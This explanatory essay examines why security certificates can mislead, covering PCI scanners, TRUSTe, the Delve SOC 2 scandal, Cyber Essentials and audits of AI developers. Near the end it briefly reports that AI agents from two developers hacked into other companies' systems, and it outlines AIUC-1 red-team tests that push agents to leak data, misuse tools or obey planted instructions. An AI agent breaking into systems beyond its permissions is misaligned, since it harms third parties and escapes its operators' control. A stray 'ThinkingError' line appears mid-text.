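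All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. One problem was that they missed some flaws entirely. None reported that the shop sent login details over an unencrypted connection. None found either of the SQL injection flaws in the login pages, more than ten years after that kind of flaw had let thieves into Heartland. Each scanner had sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Such flaws are hard to find from outside. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better, and only one of them found one of the SQL flaws.

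In the second kind of failure, the scanner detected the flaw but didn't require a fix. All six detected that the shop's database was open to connections from the internet, which should mean an automatic fail under the council's guidelines, but only scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. Better software wouldn't help here, because the software had already found the flaw. The researchers concluded that five of the six companies broke the council's scanning guidelines.

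Scanner 2, the strictest, also reported an SQL injection flaw that didn't exist, because the way the shop handled different currencies set off its test. The researchers had to rewrite harmless code to get their certificate.

The approved companies had all passed the council's test, in which they scan a flawed system under its supervision. A council member told the researchers that the council changes the flaws, among other measures, to keep scanners from gaming the test, and that it leaves out flaws scoring below 4 on a common 10-point severity scale. That cutoff can't account for the SQL injection flaws, which score 9.8.

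The self-assessment questionnaire doesn't make up for what the scans miss. The fullest version has 340 questions, and Rahaman and colleagues found that a scanner could check the answers to 31 of them. For the rest, the bank has to trust the merchant to be honest and to know its own systems.

Finally, the researchers tested 1,203 real websites that take card payments. They ran only 17 of the tests, all gentle, to avoid disrupting the sites. Of these sites, 94 percent had at least one flaw, and 86 percent had at least one that should have disqualified them from compliant status.

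By far the most common flaw behind the 86 percent figure, found on 760 sites, was loading a script from elsewhere without checking that nobody had tampered with it. Thieves have stolen card data through such scripts, but they have to get control of one first. Worse flaws were much less common. Sensitive information could travel unencrypted on 169 sites, and 112 ran an outdated remote-access program with known weaknesses. No site had left its database on the default password. The researchers didn't see the sites' certificates and assumed that most sites had passed a scan because banks require one, so some of the 1,203 may never have claimed to comply. The 86 percent figure is good evidence that violations are common among working shops, but weaker evidence about how many certified shops are in danger.

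### "Never compliant when breached"

In March 2009, Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the breach but let it keep processing payments under certain conditions, Electronic Payments International reported. Visa also removed RBS WorldPay, another processor that thieves had broken into. It asserted that "no compromised entity has been found to be" compliant at the time of its breach, according to a commentary by Evan Schuman quoted in Dissent (2009). By the end of April, Heartland had passed a new assessment and was back on both Visa's and MasterCard's lists, according to Electronic Payments International.

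Visa's position is partly fair. The standard applies all year, but a certificate records a single assessment, so a company can hold a valid certificate while breaking the rules. Assessors also make mistakes. The card rules require companies to fix SQL injection flaws, so if Heartland's web form was within the scope of the assessment, Heartland was not compliant in April 2008, whatever the assessor wrote. It makes no sense to blame a rule for a breach that happened because a company broke it.

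But this answer defends the standard by conceding that a certified firm may not meet it. A shop choosing a payment processor in the summer of 2008 could see that Heartland was on the list, but had no way to know what Visa would conclude the following March.

The claim that compliant companies don't get breached is nearly impossible to refute if compliance is judged only after the fact. When thieves break in, investigators look for violations. If they find one, they conclude that the company wasn't compliant, so the breach doesn't count as evidence that the standard is insufficient. Herley described a similar problem with security advice in general, where no experience can show that a rule was unnecessary.

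Investigators will nearly always find a violation, because there are so many rules to break. Stevens and colleagues counted 851 controls in the card standard. Suppose all of them apply to a careful company, each is in place 99.5 percent of the time, and lapses are independent. Then all 851 would be in place on about 1.4 percent of days. Investigators who looked hard enough on a random day would find a violation almost every time, even if there had been no breach.

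Nobody investigates companies that haven't been breached as thoroughly as those that have. The nearest thing to a comparison group is the survey by Rahaman and colleagues, who found disqualifying flaws on 86 percent of ordinary shopping sites with only 17 tests. Those sites are a poor match for a large processor with an annual on-site audit. Still, if most shops are out of compliance on any given day, a breached shop's non-compliance does very little to explain why thieves got in.

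Visa's claim would mean more if a random sample of certified companies with no known breach got the same forensic examination as breached companies. If investigators found violations at nearly all the breached companies but only a few of the others, the standard would deserve credit. It would also help to know whether the thieves used the violations that investigators found. Press reports of Visa's investigation put the number of violations at Heartland at eight. A missing software update on the payroll server would be relevant to the breach, unlike an out-of-date policy document.

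## Why weak certificates survive in the market

Customers may keep trusting certificates, and companies may keep paying for them, even after breaches like Heartland's. The economics of hidden quality explains why, and why a badly run certificate can mislead customers more than having none.

### Lemons

The economist George Akerlof described the basic problem in a 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad cars. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner. A lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. If buyers could tell the cars apart, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides. They can't, so a sensible buyer will offer at most the average value, $7,000, which no owner of a good car will accept. Once those owners withdraw, buyers realize that only lemons remain, and the price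 falls to $4,000 or less.

Buyers can't easily tell how secure a product is. A hospital that rents payroll software, for example, won't pay extra for a difference it can't see, so a careful vendor bears a cost that its careless rival avoids.

An honest mechanic could fix the used-car market. If he inspects cars for $200 and passes only good ones, owners of good cars will pay him and sell for close to $10,000, while owners of lemons won't pay for an inspection. But if he passes nearly everything, his certificate is worth most to owners of lemons, who have no other way to get a good price. Owners of good cars may have other evidence, such as service records or a neighbor who has ridden in the car for years. If lemon owners are more likely than others to get an inspection, and nearly all of them pass, a buyer who sees the certificate should think worse of the car. Economists call this adverse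 selection. A weakly checked certificate attracts the applicants who most need to look trustworthy, much as generous car insurance attracts bad drivers.

### The TRUSTe seal

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a "trust" seal beside forms where visitors typed an email address or card number. The best-known issuer was TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on eBay's registration page. Its rules mostly concerned privacy. A site had to disclose what information it collected and how it used that information, and accept complaints through TRUSTe. Respectable companies had founded TRUSTe, hoping that private certification would spare them government regulation. In 1999, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such programs as an alternative to comprehensive rules.

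In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), the Harvard Business School economist Edelman tested whether the seal was a good sign. He took about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, and looked up which of them held a seal. He judged how the sites behaved using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose robots tested websites. The robots typed a fresh email address into each sign-up form they found and counted the messages that later arrived there. They also installed each program they downloaded on its own simulated computer and scanned for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

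He ran the same comparison for BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Only fifty TRUSTe members were untrustworthy, but at the general rate there would have been about 23. The gap persisted when Edelman adjusted for traffic and for the type of web address, such as .com or .org. Elaborate sites might fail more often because they give the robots more to test, so he also compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. The gap narrowed but remained statistically significant.

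BBBOnLine checked its applicants more closely than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. A site had to belong to a local chapter of the Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen privacy rules. BBBOnLine's members did better than other sites, but the evidence is weak. At the general rate, about seven of 287 sites would have been bad, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7 percent of the time. Edelman claims only a limited benefit for this seal. The BBBOnLine coefficient in his table for elaborate sites is negative, which contradicts his text, so one of the two is probably a misprint.

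### What a 12 percent failure rate means

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early draft of the study. It said that on average 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal, and that every site that earned it had to change something first. It named Apple, Disney and Pfizer among its members, and argued that SiteAdvisor was a monitoring tool with no authority on privacy.

That objection has some force. SiteAdvisor mostly measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe mostly asked whether a site disclosed its practices and gave visitors a choice. A site could send its registrants hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. A single sign-up at one member, Maxmoolah.com, led to 485 emails a week. But few visitors who saw a seal with the word "trust" in it would have guessed that the promise was so narrow.

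TRUSTe also accused SiteAdvisor of sometimes erring toward calling sites untrustworthy, and added that an accreditation program like its own "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". TRUSTe meant this as a defense, but customers who rely on a seal suffer most from errors in that direction.

The 12 percent figure sounds like a rebuttal, but a seal's value depends on who applies as well as on who fails. For the odds that a site is untrustworthy, the formula is:

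odds after seeing the seal = odds before × (bad sites' application rate × bad sites' pass rate) ÷ (good sites' application rate × good sites' pass rate)

Among all the popular sites, there were 13,198 bad ones and 516,183 good ones, or about 2.6 bad for every 100 good. Among TRUSTe's members there were 50 bad and 874 good, or about 5.7 for every 100. The odds that a site was bad were therefore about 2.2 times as high among members. Equivalently, bad sites were about 2.2 times as likely as good ones to hold the seal, since 38 in every 10,000 bad sites held it, against 17 in every 10,000 good ones.

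These counts can't show how much of the 2.2 came from applications and how much from lenient checking, but TRUSTe's own pass rate of 88 percent narrows the range. If the 924 members were the 88 percent who passed, about 1,050 sites applied and 126 failed. If TRUSTe never failed a good site, all 126 were bad, so 176 bad sites applied and 50 passed. In that case, a bad site was nearly eight times as likely to apply as a good one. If TRUSTe instead failed good and bad sites at the same rate, a bad site was still 2.2 times as likely to apply. The better TRUSTe's screening was, the worse its applicants must have been. When bad sites are eight times as likely to apply as good ones, an assessor has to reject seven of every eight bad applicants just to make its seal neutral.

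Edelman's comparison doesn't test TRUSTe's other claim, that every site had to change something to get the seal. Certified sites could all have improved and still been less trustworthy than uncertified ones. In a comment below the reply, Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe, said that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies and TRUSTe's was to make companies change. A program can succeed at this while its seal misleads customers, who see the seal but not the improvement.

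Edelman and TRUSTe also disagreed about individual sites. Edelman's draft had singled out four that TRUSTe listed as certified, including Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known for installing itself without consent. TRUSTe answered that Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah had left the program and that a third site was on its public list only because of a database error. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that Direct Revenue had held the seal for at least eight months and Maxmoolah for more than thirteen, and that TRUSTe had wrongly listed some sites for at least seventeen months. Customers who checked the list during that time would have been misled about those sites.

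### Why customers don't catch on

Edelman noted that trust seals showed no sign of disappearing, even though sites would stop paying for a seal if customers learned that it meant little and ignored it. One possible reason is that some customers learn slowly and judge a seal by the companies that displayed it years ago, so the good reputation of early members helps dubious ones who join later. Other customers may never learn, and a site can still profit from a seal if there are enough of them to cover the fee.

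Companies can test whether the seal increases registrations by showing it to a random half of their visitors and comparing the two groups. Hundreds of sites renewed their seals every year, which suggests that the seal was worth paying for. Edelman also cites a study of price-comparison websites, where merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers.

TRUSTe's membership lists fit the idea of slow learning. In January 1998 TRUSTe had 28 members, none of which SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy. Of the 1,467 members in January 2000, 1.8 percent were untrustworthy, and of the 1,554 in January 2006, 3.4 percent were. (The 2006 rate is lower than 5.4 percent because it covers all members, including those too obscure for the list of popular sites.) Membership barely grew in those six years, but the number of untrustworthy members roughly doubled, from about 26 to about 53.

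But Edelman had only current ratings and applied them to the earlier lists. A bad site that closed in 2001 may have had no rating by the time he looked, which would make the early lists appear to contain fewer bad sites than they did.

BBBOnLine's history is less encouraging for strict assessors. It reported only 631 privacy certificates on its website, and applicants faced a backlog because the extra checks took time. After Edelman drafted his paper, BBBOnLine closed the privacy program to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. It kept a "reliability" seal, which had about fifty thousand members and involved less scrutiny of each. By Edelman's measure, those members were somewhat less trustworthy.

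### Who pays the assessor

Adverse selection affects who applies for a certificate, but the assessor decides who passes. Under most schemes the assessed company chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement known as auditee pays. Edelman thought tough rules especially unlikely where a certifier earns a fee for every certificate it issues and nothing for turning an applicant away. A certifier that fails a current client also loses the renewal fees.

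Vendors keep paying for their own audits partly because it is hard to get customers to split the cost. If a vendor has 200 customers and an audit costs $20,000, the customers could pay $100 each and hire the auditor themselves. But each would rather let the other 199 pay and then read the report. Only the vendor has a strong enough reason to pay for the whole audit.

Lenient certification can cause harm even when most assessors are strict. If nine of ten assessors are strict, the tenth can still certify every weak company in the market, and customers may not recognize the assessor's name on the certificate. In the test by Rahaman and colleagues, one website scanner required more repairs than its rivals, so a shop owner who wanted a quick pass had reason to choose a different one.

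TRUSTe rarely punished the companies that paid it. According to Edelman, it had revoked two certificates in ten years. Its own reports listed 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward, and TRUSTe had concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe disputed this, and pointed out that it had publicly expelled Gratis Internet, which sold 7.2 million users' details in violation of its own privacy policy, before New York's attorney general sued the company. Edelman says TRUSTe had investigated Gratis in 2004 after users complained, and cleared it.

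Still, who pays the certifier can't be the whole explanation. TRUSTe charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year, and BBBOnLine charged its sites up to $7,000. Edelman attributes BBBOnLine's better record to the Better Business Bureau's tradition of self-regulation and to local chapters that were close enough to applicants to judge them. Vendors seeking Common Criteria certification also normally hire their own laboratories, but a government-backed body has to confirm the result.

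### Delve

SOC 2 reports have the same weakness, because a company picks the accounting firm that examines it. In 2026 this became the subject of a scandal over Delve, a startup founded in 2023 that sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Delve went through the startup program Y Combinator and raised $32 million in 2025.

In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claims to work for one of Delve's clients alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself, before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and that cooperative audit firms then signed the reports (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Under the accountants' professional rules, whoever puts the controls in place can't also judge them. According to deepdelver, more than 99 percent of Delve's clients over six months had gone through the same two audit firms. If the allegations are true, this is fraud,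 which goes well beyond security theater.

deepdelver also describes what buying the service was like. Delve promised that the client would need about 10 hours of work where others needed hundreds. The price started at $15,000 and fell to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor, and for that Delve added an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if everything else had been free, the testers would have cost $30 an hour. Once inside, the client could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any of the work. The forms came already filled in, and the supporting evidence included minutes of board meetings that never took place.

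The client was partly to blame. deepdelver admits that the company knew Delve's ready-made policies were inaccurate but adopted them because nobody had time to rewrite them, and that they would mislead anyone who asked to see them. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* notes that compliance with standards such as SOC 2 can decide whether a company wins a contract. A company in that position needs the document, and the customers who need the security take no part in choosing the assessor. Some customers may not examine the report closely, since a purchasing manager who has one on file can show that she asked for it.

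Delve denied the allegations when clients raised them and, according to deepdelver, blamed jealous competitors. In April, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's site, Delve said that it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering free new audits and penetration tests, and that its templates were only starting points. Karun Kaushik, one of the founders, acknowledged that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. By then, Delve and Y Combinator had parted ways. None of this is an admission of fabricated reports.

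Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary for companies that rely on such reports, says that practices like the alleged ones are probably not the norm, though nobody can tell how common they are. It still considers SOC 2 valuable when auditors do it properly. Among other things, it suggests being curious when dozens or hundreds of organizations all report no incidents. It is hard to tell from a single clean report whether the audit was real, but easier with a thousand from the same source.

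LiteLLM, which makes open-source software for connecting applications to AI models, was a client of Delve. In March 2026, a hacking group planted code in LiteLLM that was designed to steal login credentials. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that developers typically download the software millions of times a day, and that the code was found and removed within hours. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Another hacking group claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Mercor had not confirmed this.

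No source shows that Delve's reports caused the breach. Showing that would take evidence that a particular control could have kept the malicious code out, that LiteLLM's report claimed the control was working, and that a proper audit would have found it missing and led LiteLLM to put it in place. Heartland was breached despite real audits, so LiteLLM might have been too.

The courts may eventually examine these questions. By April 23, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor strongly disputed what it called their "speculative claims". Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed federal class action in which five job applicants and workers accuse Mercor and its suppliers Delve and LiteLLM of negligently failing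 to protect their personal information. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a blog, lists what seems to be a separate case in the Northern District of Texas, where two plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on April 5 against Mercor, Delve and Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM. No court appears to have ruled on the claims against Delve, and there are no reports of a settlement or criminal charges.

### Auditors for AI companies

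AI developers are now about to hire auditors too. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as voluntary and not legally enforceable. Each company agreed to run controls that monitor its models, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

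The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes text under which an outsider assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". A SOC 2 accountant answers much the same question. The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so it can get a favorable answer even if they are intended to do too little.

On December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA, 2026). They have four weeks to choose an auditor, and may choose one before the standards exist. An auditor hired that early might be asked to help write the standards, and would then be judging its own work.

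Avani Desai, chief executive of the security assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigor. She gives the example of a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls, agreed to a narrow scope, and then issued a favorable report on them.

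Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so Desai would profit if the rules favored accredited firms. Her description of the gap doesn't depend on that interest, because the accord covers auditors in a single clause, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Her remedies deserve more suspicion. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. These would probably improve the audits, but they would also keep out some of her competitors. She does warn against pricing small developers out of audits, which is close to what happened with BBBOnLine.

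TRUSTe's problem of attracting the worst applicants hardly arises here, because all six signatories made the same promise. But customers can't use a certificate that every developer gets to tell which developer is safer. The problem could return through the choice of auditor, since the developer with the weakest controls has the most to gain from a lenient one. Customers would have trouble spotting this, because under the accord the auditors' reports go to the board committee and nobody has to publish them.

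The market for frontier AI audits is also very small. An accounting firm with a thousand SOC 2 clients can afford to lose one. A specialist that audits only frontier AI developers might have two or three clients, and losing one over a disagreement could cost it a third of its income.

### What might keep an assessor honest

Assessors also have reasons to be strict, most obviously reputation, since a firm can't sell reports that nobody believes. Reputation keeps assessors strict when failures come to light quickly and people remember who signed. Delve dropped some of its audit firms within weeks of the public accusations, but that took a leaked spreadsheet and an angry client with time to investigate. Members like Microsoft and eBay had given TRUSTe a good name, and Edelman thought TRUSTe used it up by later certifying less trustworthy sites. An assessor may prefer fees now to a reputation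 that pays off only later.

Accreditation adds someone to check the assessor, but its value depends on whether the accreditor notices bad assessments and acts on them. In the test of website scanners, the four approved companies did better than the two unapproved ones, though the sample was small and all four still passed a shop they should have failed. If deepdelver's allegations are true, professional rules did not stop accountants from signing reports they hadn't checked.

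Large enough liability would make careless reports unprofitable. Suppose a weak client pays its assessor $20,000 a year and would stay for five years if it passes, for a total of $100,000. If there is a 10 percent chance of a breach that leads to a successful $500,000 claim against the assessor, passing the client costs $50,000 on average, so leniency is still profitable. If the claim were $2 million, the average cost would be $200,000, and leniency would lose money. In practice, assessors write contracts that limit their liability. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certificates, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Trustwave cited its contract when Heartland's insurers sued.

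Edelman suggested that certifiers who fail to take reasonable care should face negligence claims. He acknowledged that similar claims against rating agencies and financial auditors had mixed results, and that more liability would make certificates more expensive. Auditors might also promise less by narrowing the scope of their certificates and adding exclusions.

So far, governments have found it easier to challenge what AI developers say about themselves. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the two states announced lawsuits on November 23, 2026, against SpaceX and the former xAI companies behind the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards were effective while Grok produced sexualized images of children and of adults who hadn't consented. Neither state is suing an auditor. But the accord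 now requires SpaceX, among other companies, to hire one, and a clean audit report would be useful to SpaceX in a case like this, so it has a reason to want a clean report whether or not the report is accurate.

The hope of repeat business can make an assessor stricter or more lenient. An assessor who returns every year learns where a client's weak points are, but also comes to depend on the fee. A client who wants to know about its weak points will keep a strict assessor, and AI developers have some reason to want this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, and each would presumably rather have heard about the weakness from an auditor. A website that paid for a seal to attract more registrations had much less to gain from learning about its weak points.

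## Does certification reduce breaches?

A certificate can improve the firms that earn it, as TRUSTe claimed its seal did, and still leave them no safer than other firms. A customer choosing between two vendors wants to know which is safer today. It is harder to find out how many breaches a certificate would prevent, which a government would want to know before making it compulsory.

### The case for checkboxes

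Checkbox certification does the most good at firms that would otherwise do nothing about security, and there are many such firms. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the British government commissioned, includes a survey of 516 organizations that had never been certified under Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security scheme. Of these, 72 percent followed no other security standard.

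Cyber Essentials requires firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, malware protection and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a firm assesses itself, a board member signs the answers and an outside body reviews them. For the "Plus" certificate, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. The scheme is meant to stop attacks that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, compares to a thief trying front doors to see which are unlocked.

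Certain government contracts have required the certificate since 2014, mainly those involving personal information or computer services. Thirty-five percent of current and former certificate holders said this requirement was their main reason for first applying. A firm that wants such a contract has to pay for certification, whatever its directors think of security.

A requirement also helps security staff persuade their managers. Suppose the only IT employee at a company of 40 people has asked for two years to replace computers that no longer receive updates, but the director always has a more urgent expense. Then a £300,000 contract requires Cyber Essentials. The old computers would fail the assessment, so the IT employee gets the money that week. In the survey, 86 percent of certificate holders said the scheme had improved senior managers' understanding of the risks, and 76 percent had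 taken steps beyond the five controls.

Finally, the list covers common attacks. A 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues, cited by Pye Tait Consulting, found that the five controls dealt with 99 percent of the weaknesses that an attacker could exploit from the internet, and that firms without the controls had dealt with none. Attackers who try thousands of targets tend to move on from a protected one, so most firms gain a lot from a few cheap controls. The evaluation warns that the scheme doesn't address advanced, targeted attacks. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page makes a broader claim, that the scheme "helps protect against almost all cyber threats".

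Certificate holders thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme, which would make the certificate nearly pointless. The evaluators suspect overconfidence, because firms said in interviews that certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. The survey can't show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway, because most invitations went through the scheme's own certifiers and firms that disliked the process may not have replied.

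### 92 percent fewer claims

In a speech published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that certified organizations were 92 percent less likely to make an insurance claim and that the government could now prove that the scheme worked. The government's evaluation, published the same day, gave a figure of 80 percent, based on claims from 2022, and called it "an indication". A 2026 UK government advertising campaign used the 92 percent figure with the words "proving it works".

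The 80 percent figure comes from the NCSC, which helps run the scheme. It compares certified organizations with uncertified ones that held the same insurance policy, which is better than comparing them with businesses in general. But firms choose whether to certify, and a firm careful enough to do so may have had fewer claims anyway.

Careful habits alone probably don't explain a gap this large. If the certificate did nothing, a 92 percent gap would mean that uncertified firms were more than 12 times as likely to claim for other reasons. But smaller differences could together produce a large gap. If certified firms were a third as likely to have an incident because they were careful, and half as likely to claim after one, they would make 83 percent fewer claims even with a useless certificate.

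The second of these differences is plausible because the scheme gives smaller certified organizations free insurance worth up to £25,000. Some of these organizations told the evaluators that they already had larger policies, so they might claim on those instead.

The government can't check the claims figure against its own records. In December 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan was asked how many organizations that reported incidents had already been certified. He replied that the government held no such data, then cited the insurance figure (Narayan 2025, *Cybercrime*).

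St. James's Place, a large wealth manager, asked the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get the Plus certificate, and the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports a reduction of around 80 percent in security incidents. Because the request went to the whole network, the result is less likely to reflect only careful firms choosing to certify. But without a similar network that didn't certify, we can't tell how much of the reduction came from the certificate. A company worried enough to make this request may have tightened security in other ways too. IASME, which delivers the scheme for the government, also cites the case in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*.

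Clark also said that organizations that require certificates from their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". Pye Tait Consulting had asked 315 organizations that use the scheme to manage suppliers whether they had noticed a reduction. Eight percent had, 35 percent hadn't, and 57 percent couldn't tell.

### Why certified firms can look worse

The choices of careful firms make a certificate look better than it is, while differences in size make it look worse. Large firms are more likely to get certified and more likely to report attacks, as figures from Pye Tait Consulting and the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* show:

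| Employees | Share of businesses certified, 2022–23 | Share reporting a breach or attack in a year, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 0.2% | 42% |
| 10–49 | 3.8% | 46% |
| 50–249 | 12.6% | 65% |
| 250 or more | 30.8% | 69% |

Large firms report more breaches than small ones because they have more to steal, more employees to fool and more people watching for trouble. A shop with four staff may never learn that somebody copied its customer list. Given their mix of sizes, about 51 percent of certified organizations would report a breach or attack even if certification had no effect, compared with 43 percent of all businesses.

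Certification could halve every firm's risk of a breach and still look harmful. In a hypothetical economy of 10,000 firms, an uncertified large firm has a 40 percent chance of a breach each year and an uncertified small one has a 4 percent chance. Certification halves both risks, but most large firms get certified and hardly any small ones do, so certified firms could still have a higher breach rate than uncertified ones.

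| Firms | Number | Breached | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, certified | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Large, uncertified | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Small, certified | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Small, uncertified | 8,800 | 352 | 4% |
| All certified | 1,000 | 164 | 16.4% |
| All uncertified | 9,000 | 432 | 4.8% |

Certified firms are more than three times as likely to have a breach, but a manager who dropped her firm's certificate because of this statistic would double the firm's risk.

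Comparing large firms only with large firms solves the problem here, because size is the only difference I built into the example.

ThinkingError

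## What AI companies show, and what lies outside it

Cyber Essentials helps most at firms that would otherwise do nothing about security, and the large AI developers are not such firms. A bank that wants a chatbot for its staff can get ordinary security reports, new certificates made for AI, and the developer's reports on its own models from any of them. These documents differ in what was examined and who examined it.

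| Document | What somebody examines | Who does it | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls over one service | An accounting firm the company hires | How the model behaves |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The process for managing information security | A certification body | Whether a given system would survive an attack |
| ISO 42001 certificate | The process for managing AI | A certification body | Any particular model |
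| AIUC-1 certificate | One AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC, the standard's author, and an auditor | The company's other agents and its internal work |
| System card | A model, before release | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Models the developer hasn't released |
| Safety framework | Nothing, since it is a promise | Nobody, unless the developer arranges it | Whether the developer keeps the promise |

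### Certificates for the company

OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates to business customers. These serve the same purpose for an AI developer as for a payroll vendor. A bank whose staff will paste contracts into a chatbot has good reason to ask who at the developer can read them, and a SOC 2 accountant checks this. The accountant doesn't check whether the chatbot will invent a court case or help someone write a virus.

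A SOC 2 report usually covers the service that customers buy. METR's report, for instance, left out its sandboxes. This exclusion is normal, since the report is for people who rely on the finished platform.

The AICPA has published a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until January 15, 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG expects accountants to have to determine when a client's use of AI matters to the examination, including its use in running controls. If a vendor lets a model approve routine requests for access to customer records, for example, the model becomes a control. An accountant would normally test such a control by sampling past approvals, but the model might answer the same request differently tomorrow.

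ISO 42001 is the nearest equivalent of ISO 27001 for AI. It requires companies to set up, run and keep improving an AI management system, as the accounting firm Aprio (2026) explains in announcing that it can now issue the certificates. The management system is a set of procedures and responsibilities, and no model has to pass a test. An auditor can check that a developer has a procedure for reviewing models before release and that the last ten releases followed it. The paperwork would be in order even if the reviewers had misjudged the tenth model. In that case, the auditor should at least ask on the next visit what the company changed after the mistake.

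Any organization that develops, deploys or relies on AI can apply, so a hotel chain with a booking assistant can hold the same certificate as a company training the most capable models.

Certifying a developer's process for reviewing models has one advantage over certifying the models themselves. Developers replace their models every few months, so a certificate for a model would soon be out of date, while the review process may stay the same for years.

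Certifiers face more checks than most assessors in this field. Aprio had to satisfy ANAB, an American accreditation body, that its certification work was competent, consistent and impartial. ISO has also written a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a notice from Estonia's standards body. Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, before that standard came out. The general rules for certifiers already applied, so the timing is no reason to think the certificate is a bad one.

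### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to what people worry about. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. It certifies particular agents, while ISO 42001 certifies organizations. According to KPMG, certificate holders include KPMG itself, the coding tools Cursor and Lovable, and the legal AI company Harvey.

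The process takes most organizations four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). It starts with choosing which agents to assess. AIUC then looks for gaps in the client's safeguards and policies and helps close them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent, trying, among other things, to make it state falsehoods, leak data, misuse its tools or obey instructions planted by an attacker. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that became an AIUC-1 auditor in November, says that auditors examine the production code, configuration and logs, while AIUC's testing includes thousands of hostile prompts.

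A payment card assessor reads the results of penetration tests that the company arranged, whereas the AIUC-1 certifier runs the attacks itself, so its assessment goes deeper. AIUC-1 also addresses the date gap better than most, because AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between the annual audits. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results. They should also ask which model the agent was running, because a vendor can replace it in an afternoon, long before the next quarterly test.

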